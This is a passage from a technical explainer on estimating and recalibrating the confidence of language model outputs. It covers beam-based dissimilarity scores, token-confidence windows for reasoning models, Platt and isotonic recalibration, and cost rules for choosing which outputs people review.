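Nobody can compute d_out, because there are too many other outputs. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore replace |d_in − d_out| by its largest possible value, 1, and σ by its largest possible value, 1/2. The result is a condition that needs only the beams' total probability:

m > 1 − 1/(2√M).

For ten beams this gives the threshold of 0.842 from the previous section, which only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions reached.

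However, replacing σ with 1/2 makes the threshold too low to guarantee that beams are more accurate. The guarantee requires using the smallest error that samples could have, but a σ of 1/2 gives the largest. Suppose ten beams have a total probability of 0.9 and all agree with the displayed answer, while every other output contradicts it. The true dissimilarity is 0.1 and the beams give an estimate of 0, so their error is 0.1. Here σ is 0.3, so the typical error of ten samples is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095. The samples are slightly more accurate even though the beams' total probability is above the threshold of 0.842.

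A lower bound on σ gives a valid condition. The variance σ² is at least m(1 − m)(d_in − d_out)², the part due to the difference between the beams and the other outputs. Substituting this bound shows that beams are at least as accurate as samples whenever m is at least M/(M + 1). For ten beams that threshold is 0.909, which even fewer questions can reach.

Beams can still be more accurate than samples when they cover far less of the probability. Suppose the beams have a total probability of only 0.4, and that 30% of their weight and 50% of the remaining probability contradict the displayed answer. The error of the beams is then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, compared with about 0.16 for ten samples. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

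### Results on six datasets and six models

Fadeeva and colleagues used the base and post-trained versions of three small open-weight models. Two of the six datasets contain questions to answer from memory (TriviaQA and WebQuestions), two supply a passage (CoQA and HotpotQA), and two are multiple-choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge). Each method had ten candidates, and the displayed answer came from greedy decoding. These are the prediction-rejection ratios (PRRs), averaged over the datasets:

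| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Dissimilarity, samples | Dissimilarity, beams | CoCoA, beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.344 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.426 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.401 | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.345 |
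| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.473 |
| Qwen 3 8B, post-trained | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.347 |

Beams raised the PRR of dissimilarity for all six models, but by only 0.001 to 0.046. Most of the margins of error in the paper are between 0.02 and 0.04, so the consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than any single gain. The PRR fell on some individual datasets, for example from 0.626 to 0.611 for the base version of Gemma on HotpotQA.

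For the base models, the larger gain came from scoring the displayed answer instead of the question. Replacing semantic entropy with dissimilarity, using the same kind of samples, raised PRR by 0.091 for Llama, 0.229 for Gemma and 0.158 for Qwen. Semantic entropy was no better than the sequence probability on two of the three base models. Its implementation gave every class equal weight, which may have lowered its PRR. Using beams and probability weights raised its PRR for base Gemma from 0.401 to 0.472, but this changed both the candidates and the formula.

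The advantage shrank after post-training. For post-trained Gemma, dissimilarity computed from either samples or beams did worse than sequence probability, and CoCoA did best. Since most people use post-trained models, a score that combines agreement with the answer's probability looks like the safer choice.

Fadeeva and colleagues found that beams helped only with very short answers, and their advantage over samples became negligible at about seven tokens. On TriviaQA, five beams were nearly as good as fifteen, and on multiple-choice questions two were enough. A service that returns a name or a date could therefore use a narrow beam search, but one that writes full sentences would gain little over sampling.

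The choice of correctness function may favour dissimilarity. AlignScore, which judges whether one text is consistent with another, rated the answers, and an entailment model measured the similarity between candidates. These tasks are closely related, so the two models may make some of the same mistakes. As a check, the paper replaces the entailment model with one trained to rate sentence similarity. For the base version of Gemma, the score for dissimilarity with beams fell from 0.650 to 0.598, still well above the 0.471 for sequence probability.

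### Consistent errors and several right answers

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. They exclude errors that a model makes every time, such as a misconception it learned from its training text. Repeated runs can't reveal such an error because the samples all agree.

Several measurements suggest that consistent errors are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) drew ten samples per question from the post-trained Llama 3 8B on SQuAD. About 12% of false answers were identical across all ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all samples had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on the misconceptions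 in TruthfulQA. Average entropy was close to zero for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060).

Beams can make a consistent error look even more certain. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, Gemma answered that Tim Allen plays Charlie in the *Santa Clause* films, but Allen plays Charlie's father and Eric Lloyd plays Charlie. Seven of ten samples repeated the mistake, which gave a dissimilarity of 0.427. The ten beams had about 40% of the total probability, and "Tim Allen" had most of that, so weighting the beams by probability lowered the dissimilarity to 0.313. The correct answer was the last of the ten beams, with a probability of 0.004.

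Grouping also treats different correct answers as disagreement. If the samples split evenly between Perl and Reines in the Nobel Prize example, the semantic entropy is 0.69 and the dissimilarity of either answer is 0.5, the same as if one name were wrong. An entailment model can detect that the names differ, but not that the question allows both.

### Confidence within a single output

When samples agree on a wrong answer, the token probabilities may still contain some evidence of doubt. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which two post-trained models gave a confidence of at least 0.95. Agreement among ten samples barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8B Qwen model. The entropy of the next-token distribution did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. Even when one token has nearly all the probability, how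 the rest is spread over other tokens is informative.

For reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer, an average over all tokens can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore measure confidence in local windows. They start from a score for each position i,

C_i = −(1/k) × (sum of ln P_i(j) over the k most probable tokens j).

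The confidence C_i at position i is the average negative natural log of the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. It is high when the distribution is concentrated on one token, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80. The method averages C_i over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A solution's score is then the lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over the last 2,048 tokens, called tail confidence.

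Fu and colleagues used these scores to choose among many solutions to the same problem. They sampled 512 solutions, kept the 10% with the highest score, and took a vote weighted by confidence. These are some of the accuracies on competition maths, in per cent:

| Model and competition | One solution | Majority vote of 512 | Vote after filtering by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
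| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |

Each competition has 30 problems, so the gain on AIME is about one problem and the same model's loss on HMMT is slightly more than one. The gain for DeepSeek-8B is about four problems. The main comparison does not show that local windows caused the gains, because it includes no vote that filters solutions by their average confidence over all tokens. Stopping a solution as soon as its window average fell too low cut the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

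Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested the lowest-window score on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The study sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 maths problems and measured how often a right solution scored above a wrong one for the same problem:

| AUROC within problems | Competition problems (MATH500) | School problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
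| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

A longer solution has more windows, so its lowest window average tends to be lower by chance. Mallappa confirmed this within single solutions. As the text grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74 on the competition problems. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which breaks up slow drifts in confidence, reduced this drop to 0.15.

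These results come from one small model, and many of its solutions were shorter than a single window. They do not rule out a benefit for the larger models and harder problems that Fu and colleagues studied, where length may matter less. Both studies also compare solutions to the same problem, whereas a reviewer has to compare answers to different questions. A score that is useful for picking the best of 512 solutions may be poor at identifying the questions on which all 512 are wrong.

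## Turning a score into a probability with labelled examples

A ratio of 291 or a tail thinness of 0.27 describes only how probability falls off along a list of candidates, so neither is a probability of being right. Finding out how often outputs with a tail thinness of 0.27 are right requires collecting such outputs and checking them. Recalibration does this for the whole range of a score, using labelled examples to fit a function that turns each score into an estimated probability of being right.

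Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, showed that a shape score can mislead when it is read as a probability without conversion. Their model, Laya, chooses among listed options rather than generating text, and gives each option a probability. It also gives a score based on entropy, which is high when a few options have most of the probability. This score ranked the answers almost as well as the top probability did, but as a probability it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.307, against 0.072 for the top probability. The score averaged 0.469, although the model answered 68.8% of the questions correctly.

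### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T, as in the first section, but chooses T to fit labelled examples. Software looks for the value that gives the lowest log loss on them, which is above 1 if the model is overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that this single number was often the most effective correction for image and document classifiers. For a score s between 0 and 1, the method works on the log-odds z = ln(s / (1 − s)), and the recalibrated probability is

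q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is. The method therefore assumes that outputs scored 0.5 are right half the time, and that all other scores are too extreme by the same factor.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older type of classifier, fits two numbers instead of one:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b))).

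The term b shifts the whole curve, so a score of 0.5 can become any probability. Since z can be any number, the method also works for scores that don't lie between 0 and 1. For the ratio, z could be its natural logarithm. If the labelled examples gave a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, a ratio of 291 would become 0.79 and a ratio of 1 would become 0.18. Platt scaling assumes that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in z, which may not be true.

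### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. It fits a rising step function with the smallest possible squared error. Suppose someone has checked eight outputs and sorted them by tail thinness:

| Tail thinness | Right (1) or wrong (0) | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.33 |
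| 0.22 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The procedure goes through the labels from the lowest score to the highest and merges neighbours whenever a later value is below an earlier one. The 1 at 0.08 comes before a 0, so the two merge into a block with an average of 0.5. The next label is 0, which is below 0.5, so it joins the block and the average drops to 0.33. In the same way, the outputs at 0.22, 0.27 and 0.35 form a block with an average of 0.67. A new output with a tail thinness of 0.27 would get a probability of 0.67.

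The top step is exactly 1 because of a single right answer, which is too little evidence to justify releasing translations unread. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the calibration error on the fitting data is always 0, because each step equals the share of right outputs in its block. Testing whether the map works therefore requires fresh examples.

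Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) showed in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* that the function can have at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) steps for n labelled examples. For 50 examples the maximum is 13. Because there are so few steps, each tends to average over several examples, which allowed them to prove the first guarantee that the ECE of isotonic regression shrinks towards zero as n grows, whatever the distribution of the data. No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling, which gives every score its own probability. In practice the guarantee is weak, because the bound shrinks roughly as √(ln(n) / n^(1/3)), which is still about 0.37 for a million examples.

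### How many labels each method needs

Khan and Misri varied the number of labelled examples. Temperature scaling came close to its lowest error with 10 examples per group of similar questions. Platt scaling needed about 20 to reach a similarly low error, and isotonic regression needed about 80. With 320 per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error. The items were synthetic and labelled by a language model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other data.

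Isotonic regression was also unstable on small labelled sets when *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared several methods on confidence scores from language models. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, and temperature scaling did worst overall. Platt scaling and isotonic regression differed in calibration error by only about 0.005, well within the margins of error.

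### Why recalibration does not improve the ranking

As the second section showed, applying a strictly increasing function to a score leaves its AUROC and rank correlations unchanged. *proxymate* (2026) concludes that a score that ranks badly should be replaced rather than recalibrated. According to *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012), accurate probabilities combine the best possible ranking with the right increasing function; recalibration supplies only the function.

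Isotonic regression gives every output on a step the same value, so it is not strictly increasing. In the example above, the AUROC is 0.69 for the original scores and 0.81 for the fitted probabilities. It rises because pairs in the wrong order, such as the right output at 0.27 and the wrong one at 0.35, become ties, which count as half. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the curve whose area is the AUROC becomes its own convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging curve around it, so the area cannot shrink on the fitting data. On new data, some of these ties will replace pairs that were in the right order. Outputs that had the same score still get the same probability.

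Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence when it acts on a whole distribution rather than a single score. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.6 and its only alternative has 0.4, while in another distribution the top answer has 0.55 and 45 alternatives have 0.01 each. With T = 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.69 and the second's to 0.99. The order reverses because the scaled probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives, which the original score does not reflect.

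Fitting a separate map for each group of inputs can also change the ranking. Laya's top probability was too high by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and too low by 0.05 on most questions with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered the groups' average error from 0.143 to 0.073. With one cut-off aimed at a 10% error rate, the model could then answer 46.3% of the questions instead of 6.9%. The extra information here was the number of options, but for a text generator the groups might be language pairs or ranges of output length.

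### Token probabilities in worked solutions

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of recalibration on text generators in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. They tested five open-weight, post-trained models on mathematics, using 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, 400 from the harder GSMHard and 300 from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Each model wrote out a solution and then its final number, which software compared with the correct answer.

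One confidence score was the average probability of the tokens in the final number. Another was the average over all the tokens in the solution, including the working. The ECEs before any recalibration were:

| Model | GSM8K, answer | GSM8K, whole solution | GSMHard, answer | GSMHard, whole solution | SVAMP, answer | SVAMP, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.169 | 0.057 |
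| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.175 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.244 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.057 | 0.032 |

The whole solution had the lower error in all 15 cases. The answer tokens were overconfident because their probabilities were almost always close to 1. Qwen3 8B solved 81.0% of the GSMHard problems, and its error of 0.190 equals the share it got wrong. By the time a model writes its final number, the working has usually determined that number, so the token is highly probable even if the working contains a mistake.

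Ma and colleagues found more evidence of mistakes in the solution steps. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the average token probability started the same in right and wrong solutions, then tended to rise in the right ones and fall in the wrong ones. They conclude that many small differences add up to a useful signal.

### Comparing the score with a constant

The low ECEs do not by themselves show that the whole-solution score contains such a signal. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.4% of the GSM8K problems, so a score of 0.824 for every solution would have an ECE of 0. An average token probability that happens to lie near 0.8 would look well calibrated even if it were unrelated to correctness. Ma and colleagues report no AUROC, but they do report Brier scores. A constant equal to the accuracy q has a Brier score of q(1 − q), and a score that separates right solutions from wrong ones should do better than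 that:

| Model and problems | Accuracy | ECE, whole solution | Brier, whole solution | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.131 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.133 | 0.143 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.416 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3 8B, SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
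| Qwen3 8B, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.169 | 0.154 |

On GSM8K, Llama's score is about 10% better than the constant, so it contains a little information about which solutions are right. Qwen3 8B's score has an ECE of 0.006, the lowest of any score in the study before recalibration, but its Brier score is barely better than the constant's.

On GSMHard the same score from Llama is far worse than the constant, because it stayed near 0.8 while accuracy fell to 0.35. It still contains some information. If the scores were too high throughout, as the large error suggests, subtracting 0.457 from each would lower the Brier score to about 0.207, slightly better than the constant's 0.228. The low ECE on GSM8K was therefore mostly due to the scores happening to lie close to the accuracy on that dataset.

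The results for the geometric mean of the token probabilities support this reading. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so using it lowers the scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the ECE from 0.457 to 0.320 on GSMHard, where the scores were too high, but raised it from 0.053 to 0.117 on GSM8K. Decoding settings may matter too. Ma and colleagues sampled from Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1 and from the other models at 0.6 or 0.7. Lower temperatures favour more probable tokens and so raise the average.

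### P(True) and dropout

For Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) had an ECE of 0.097 on GSM8K and 0.333 on GSMHard. Computing P(True) normally requires processing the question and solution again. Ma and colleagues also tried asking the P(True) question directly after the solution, in the same text. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average and matched or improved the ECE in 10 of 15 cases, but it raised Llama's ECE on GSMHard to 0.465. That increase is consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

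Another score measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens varied when the model was run repeatedly on the same solution with dropout. It stabilised after about five runs. Dropout gave the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, including 0.152 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Ma and colleagues had chosen the dropout rate for each model and dataset using 100 labelled problems, and the rate largely determines the level of the score. On those problems, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered Llama's ECE on GSMHard from 0.308 to 0.141 but raised it on GSM8K from 0.159 to 0.576. Choosing the rate this way is a crude form of recalibration. Even with the chosen rate, the Brier score on GSMHard was 0.252, worse than the constant's 0.228.

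### What recalibration achieved

Ma and colleagues then fitted maps on separate labelled problems, 7,473 for GSM8K, 919 for GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP. The ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Score and method | GSM8K | GSMHard | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, unchanged | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.169 |
| Answer tokens, temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| Answer tokens, isotonic regression | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.020 |
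| Whole solution, unchanged | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.057 |
| Whole solution, isotonic regression | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| P(True), unchanged | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.099 |
| P(True), Platt scaling | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.039 |
| P(True), isotonic regression | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.045 |

Isotonic regression removed about 90% of the error for answer tokens on GSMHard. For the average answer-token probability, it did better than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For P(True), isotonic regression and Platt scaling did about equally well.

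A score can have a low ECE after recalibration and still be useless. For Qwen3 4B, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the answer tokens to 0.019 on GSM8K and 0.077 on GSMHard. But the Brier scores were 0.059 and 0.217, while always predicting the test accuracy would have given 0.058 and 0.210. The recalibrated scores therefore conveyed little beyond how often the model is right. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the recalibrated answer tokens had a Brier score of 0.134, better than the 0.145 from always predicting the test accuracy and close to the whole solution's 0.131. Before recalibration, the ECEs of these two scores differed by a factor of three, although the scores contained nearly the same amount of information.

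Even after isotonic regression on thousands of labelled examples, the Llama models had an ECE of 0.05 to 0.08 on GSM8K, which is more than chance would explain. One possible reason is that the labelled examples came from GSM8K's public training set. A model that had already seen those problems would solve a larger share of them than of the test problems, so the fitted probabilities would be too high on the test problems.

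For Llama 3.1 8B, 50 labelled examples were enough for a large improvement on all three datasets, and GSMHard needed the fewest. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of errors in the sample. The model gets about 32 of 50 random GSMHard problems wrong, compared with about nine of 50 from GSM8K. They suggest including extra wrong answers when labels are scarce. The fit would then have to give those examples less weight, or the map would underestimate accuracy.

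The success with 50 examples is also less impressive than it sounds, because when nearly all the scores are close to 1, the correction mostly lowers them to the average accuracy. That average can be estimated from 50 examples with a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07. It takes many more examples to find out whether outputs scored 0.95 are right more often than those scored 0.90.

### Maps that fail on other problems or models

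All three methods assume that future outputs resemble the labelled ones, as Guo and colleagues state. Ma and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by fitting a map in one setting and applying it unchanged in another. These are some of the changes in ECE for answer tokens, compared with no recalibration, where Llama is Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen is Qwen3 4B:

| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
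|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

A map learned on hard problems lowers scores too much on easy ones. An isotonic map fitted to Llama's GSMHard answers gave an ECE of 0.355 on GSM8K, more than twice the error with no map. A map fitted to GSM8K answers did not lower the GSMHard scores enough, but those scores had been close to 1, so even a small reduction improved calibration.

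The same P(True) score can correspond to very different chances of being right on different sets of problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, Platt scaling gave a = 0.53 and b = 0.48 on GSM8K, and a = 0.57 and b = −1.74 on GSMHard. If these were fitted to the log-odds of P(True), a score of 0.9 corresponds to an 84% chance of being right on GSM8K and a 38% chance on GSMHard. Someone who doesn't know which kind of problem the model will get can't tell which curve to use.

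The largest failures occurred when a map fitted on one model was applied to another. The isotonic map fitted on Qwen had an ECE of 0.624 on Llama's GSM8K answers, and the largest gap in any bin was also 0.624. These figures and the Brier score of 0.534 imply that the map gave essentially every answer a probability of 0.20, although Llama was right 82.4% of the time. Qwen's answer tokens usually have probabilities very close to 1, so a slightly lower value is a sign that Qwen may be wrong but is normal for Llama.

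Temperature scaling failed in a similar way. The best temperature on GSM8K was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE was 0.824, the same as its accuracy, so its scores must have been close to 0. Dividing Llama's logits by 3.90 probably spread the probability over so much of the vocabulary that the chosen tokens got almost none.

This also casts doubt on the apparent success in the last row of the table. With Qwen's temperature from GSMHard, Llama's scores again fell close to 0. The ECE still improved because Llama's accuracy on GSMHard is 0.35, which is closer to 0 than to the original scores near 1. A developer who replaces a model should therefore collect new labels, even if the old map happens to lower the ECE.

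### Expected quality for translations and summaries

Translation quality is a matter of degree, so one can either have translators label each output as usable or not and fit the same maps to those labels, or map the score to expected quality on a chosen metric. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues compared four ways of mapping scores to expected quality, using two open-weight base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The data covered question answering, mathematics, translation from French and German into English, and summaries of news articles.

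Linear scaling maps the lowest score in a set of examples to 0 and the highest to 1. Quantile scaling replaces each output's score with the share of examples that scored lower. These methods use no labels, so they cannot account for how good the outputs are. Quantile scaling, for instance, gives an average confidence of about 0.5 whether the translations are excellent or terrible.

The other two methods use the measured quality of the examples. Binning groups the examples by score and returns the average quality of the group a score falls in. The second, a variant called centred isotonic regression, places each step's value at the middle of its block and joins these points with straight lines, so different scores generally keep different values. In the worked example above, a tail thinness of 0.27 would become about 0.65 instead of 0.67, and one of 0.22 would become about 0.54.

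For almost all the confidence scores in the benchmark, binning and isotonic regression gave a clearly lower mean squared error between confidence and quality than the methods without labels. Isotonic regression also largely preserved the ranking, changing the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) by no more than 0.001 for 22 of 23 scores and by 0.031 for the other. Binning changed some rankings substantially, because its values need not rise with the score. It lowered the PRR of one score by 0.375 and raised that of P(True) by 0.784, presumably by reversing a score that had ranked outputs backwards. Vashurin and colleagues recommend isotonic regression.

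They fitted each map on all the tasks together, so the result is less informative about any single task. Stable LM's output had an average AlignScore of 0.85 for French translations and 0.03 for news summaries. A shared map gives a translation and a summary with the same confidence score the same expected quality, which can't be right for both. The choice of metric also matters: the same summaries averaged 0.21 on ROUGE-L. A hospital would need a map for its own kind of document, fitted to a measure of quality that its translators trust.

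Even a suitable map can only be as informative as the score behind it. These are some of the benchmark's PRRs for Stable LM, from curves that stop at a rejection rate of 50%. COMET is a neural metric of translation quality:

| Score | Summaries, AlignScore | German translation, COMET | German translation, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
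| Semantic entropy | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Similarity in meaning among samples | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The sequence probability ranks summaries by quality no better than chance, so a well-fitted map from score to quality would give nearly every summary the same expected quality. Estimates based on agreement among samples would vary somewhat more. The sequence probability is also less informative for long outputs generally. Over all tasks and both models, its PRR fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those above 210, while the similarity score's PRR stayed at about 0.63. Part of the similarity score's advantage may arise because AlignScore resembles the entailment model that compares the samples.

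### Recalibrating the ratio and tail thinness

Nobody appears to have recalibrated the ratio or tail thinness. Flores and colleagues measured only how the scores correlate with quality, and searches of preprints by the paper's title and the names of its methods found no study that fits either score to labelled outcomes. The closest evidence is from the LM-Polygraph benchmark, which recalibrated several scores based on entropy, but none that uses the probabilities of a list of beams.

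A user could fit a curve from the score to a probability with the same labelled examples used to choose k or the temperature, but should keep some of them for testing. If most questions have short answers and labels are few, Platt scaling on the logarithm of the ratio would be a reasonable start.

The resulting probability would still have the limits of the original score. In the earlier example, tail thinness was 0.27 both in case B, where all three leading answers were right, and in case D, where only one was. Suppose the two cases are equally common and the system shows one of the three leading answers at random. The answer shown is then certain to be right in B and has a one-in-three chance of being right in D, so a perfectly fitted map would turn 0.27 into the average, 0.67. That probability would be calibrated over the two cases together, but too low in B and twice the true chance in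 D.

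## Choosing which outputs a person should review

A hospital with one translator might have time to check only fifty discharge notes a day, so it checks the ones with the lowest confidence scores. When the number of reviews is fixed and every error does the same harm, only the ranking of the outputs matters, and the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is a good guide to which score to use. A hospital that can hire more translators has to decide how many checks are worth paying for, which requires calibrated probabilities.

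### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output is right, C the cost of an error that reaches the user, c the cost of a review, and r the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Releasing the output unread has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Reviewing it costs c, and some errors still get through, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × C. Reviewing is cheaper when

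(1 − p) × r × C > c,

which is the same as p < 1 − c / (r × C).

If an error costs $100, a review costs $10 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the hospital should review every output whose chance of being right is below 1 − 10/80 = 0.875. If reviewers caught only 40% of errors, this threshold would fall to 0.75. If they caught 10% or less, no review would save more than it cost.

Developers often choose a threshold without stating these costs. Nyckel's *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, a guide for users of a classification service, suggests automatically accepting predictions that score at least 0.95 in medical triage and at least 0.85 in support ticket routing. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, these thresholds imply that an error costs 25 times as much as a review in triage and about 8 times as much in ticket routing. A serious medical error could easily cost a thousand times as much as a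 review, which would put the threshold at 0.999. The *Thresholding User Guide*, written for a toolkit from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, instead has users decide how much each kind of right and wrong decision is worth before they set a threshold.

When some errors do more harm than others, choosing what to review requires calibrated probabilities, even with a fixed review budget. Suppose a note about drug doses has a 95% chance of being right and an error in it would cost $1,000, while an appointment letter has a 70% chance of being right and an error would cost $100. If the translator catches 80% of errors, reviewing the note prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40, and reviewing the letter prevents 0.30 × 0.8 × $100 = $24. The translator should therefore check the note first, although it has the higher confidence score.

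### What an overconfident score does

Suppose outputs scored 0.95 are right only 70% of the time. The cost rule releases them unread because 0.95 is above 0.875, but reviewing them would save an average of 0.3 × 80 − 10 = $14 each.

The ten outputs from the second section show how much the choice of rule matters. Five are right and five are wrong. Score A ranks them perfectly but gives all of them at least 0.90, and score B gives all of them 0.5. With the costs above, the expected total costs are:

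| Score | Five lowest-scored outputs reviewed | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, perfect ranking but overconfident | $150 | $500 |
| B, calibrated but no ranking | $350 | $200 |

With a budget of five reviews, score A selects exactly the five errors, and the reviewer catches four of them on average. Under the cost rule, score A selects no outputs, because all its scores are above the threshold. Score B selects all ten under the same rule, which is expensive but still much better than reviewing none. Recalibrating score A would reduce its cost under the cost rule to $150 as well.

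Some errors score high because the model gives a wrong answer much more probability than the alternatives, as in Flan-T5's confident mistranslations. Recalibration doesn't help catch these errors, because they rank above most correct outputs and so stay out of the reviewer's queue under either rule. The reviewers' corrections don't reveal these errors either, because reviewers see only low-scored outputs. To estimate how many errors it is releasing, the hospital also has to check a random sample of the notes it would otherwise release unread.

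### Highlighting doubtful code

Token probabilities could also show a reviewer where to look within an output. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python tasks, starting from faulty code that OpenAI's Codex model had written. The code had no highlights in one task, highlights on improbable tokens in another, and highlights on the tokens most likely to need editing in the third. The order of the tasks and the type of highlighting were random.

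A token counted as improbable if its probability was below 0.694. To find the tokens that were likely to need editing, Vasconcelos and colleagues had other programmers correct the same code, six for each task, and highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total. The average results were:

| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
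|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens brought no measurable benefit. Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, but the advantage of edit-based highlights over no highlights was only marginally significant. The differences in the number of unit tests passed could be due to chance.

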